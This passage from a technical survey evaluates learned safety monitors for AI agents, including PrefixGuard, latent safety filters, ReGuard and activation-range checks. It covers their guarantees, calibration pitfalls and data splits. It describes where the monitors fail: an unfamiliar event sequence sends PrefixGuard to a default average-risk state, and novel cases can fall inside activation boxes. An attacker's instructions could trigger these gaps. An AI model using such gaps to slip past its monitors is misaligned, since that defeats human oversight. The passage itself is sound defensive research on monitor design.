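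A monitor that learns from safety labels can detect danger directly, provided the activations contain the relevant information. Kim and colleagues tested whether they do by training a linear classifier on the activations of their world models' encoders. For overheated wax, the classifier on the color camera's encoder was 87.0% accurate, but this figure was inflated because overheating was rare. Averaged equally over safe and unsafe cases, its accuracy was 62.6%, where guessing gives 50%. With infrared images, this average was 98.3%.

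Mootz, Amani and Akhavian ran a stricter test with 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which made the same push safe in one and unsafe in the other. The classifier on the finished world model assigned both scenes the same label in every pair, although the block was visible in the images. The separate encoder's filter classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs. Ray's test of language-model judges used similar pairs.

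### Guarantees, inspection and unfamiliar cases

| Method | What it can guarantee | What a person can inspect | What happens in unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixGuard | a limit on false alarms in successful runs, on average | the path through the automaton, but event types only through examples | nobody has measured it on new tasks |
| Latent safety filter | a limit on missed unsafe actions, on average, if calibrated | the images and the filter's verdict, but not the meaning of the latent state | it may block safe actions or allow unsafe ones |
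| ReGuard | nothing formal | the definition of failure and the replacement action | it depends on what the simulator covered |
| Activation boxes | an alarm for anything outside the recorded ranges | the ranges, but not necessarily what a neuron represents | it misses new cases that fall inside a box |

Both average limits require future runs to resemble the calibration data. For the maze, that data came from random actions, so the limit doesn't formally cover the actions a planner chooses.

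When an event sequence has no recorded transition, PrefixGuard's automaton moves to a default state, which the method assigns the average risk in the calibration data. This happened at fewer than 0.2% of test steps, but every test task also occurred in training. An attacker's instructions could produce unfamiliar sequences far more often, so a safety monitor should not copy this default. A shield would do better to hold the next irreversible action.

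### Separate data for choosing and certifying

Learned features make it easy to overestimate how well a monitor works. In an extreme case, the learned feature is "this history is one of the 50 violations in our records", so the monitor detects all 50 but will miss every new one.

Choosing among a few honest candidates causes a milder form of the same error. Suppose a designer tries 20 sets of features on 50 known violations, and each set really misses 10% of violations. The chance that a particular set misses at most one of the 50 is

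0.9⁵⁰ + 50 · 0.1 · 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 3.4%.

If the sets make independent errors, the chance that at least one of the 20 appears to miss 2% or less is 1 − 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. Any such set will still miss 10% in use.

Conformal calibration doesn't correct this. If the designer chose the features because they gave the known violations high scores, a new violation will tend to score lower, so it is not exchangeable with them. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian therefore require in their theorem that the encoder and the score be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. They settled all models and settings before generating the last 1,000 of their 3,000 episodes, which they used for calibration and testing.

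Huang and colleagues split their runs into four parts: 70% for training, and 10% each for choosing a version of the network, setting the threshold and testing. This split supports the limit on the network's false alarms. The automaton's alarms have weaker support because the same calibration runs determine both the risk of each state and the threshold, so the researchers describe that threshold as an empirical setting. They also derived their five retail rules from the 94 failed runs and then counted 19 violations in those same runs, so that count doesn't predict how often the rules would catch new failures.

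The split between training and test data also has to match the claim. PrefixGuard is tested on new runs of tasks it saw in training, so the results apply to further attempts at known tasks. A designer has to keep whole tasks out of training to support a claim about new tasks, and whole families of attacks to support a claim about new attackers.

Counterexample-guided refinement can reuse its counterexamples freely because it ends with a proof that covers every state of the model. A monitor certified from samples has no such proof. If it fails certification and the designer changes its features in response, the old certification data has become training data, and the revised monitor needs new data for certification. Adding a predicate after a failed Markov test requires fresh logs for the same reason.
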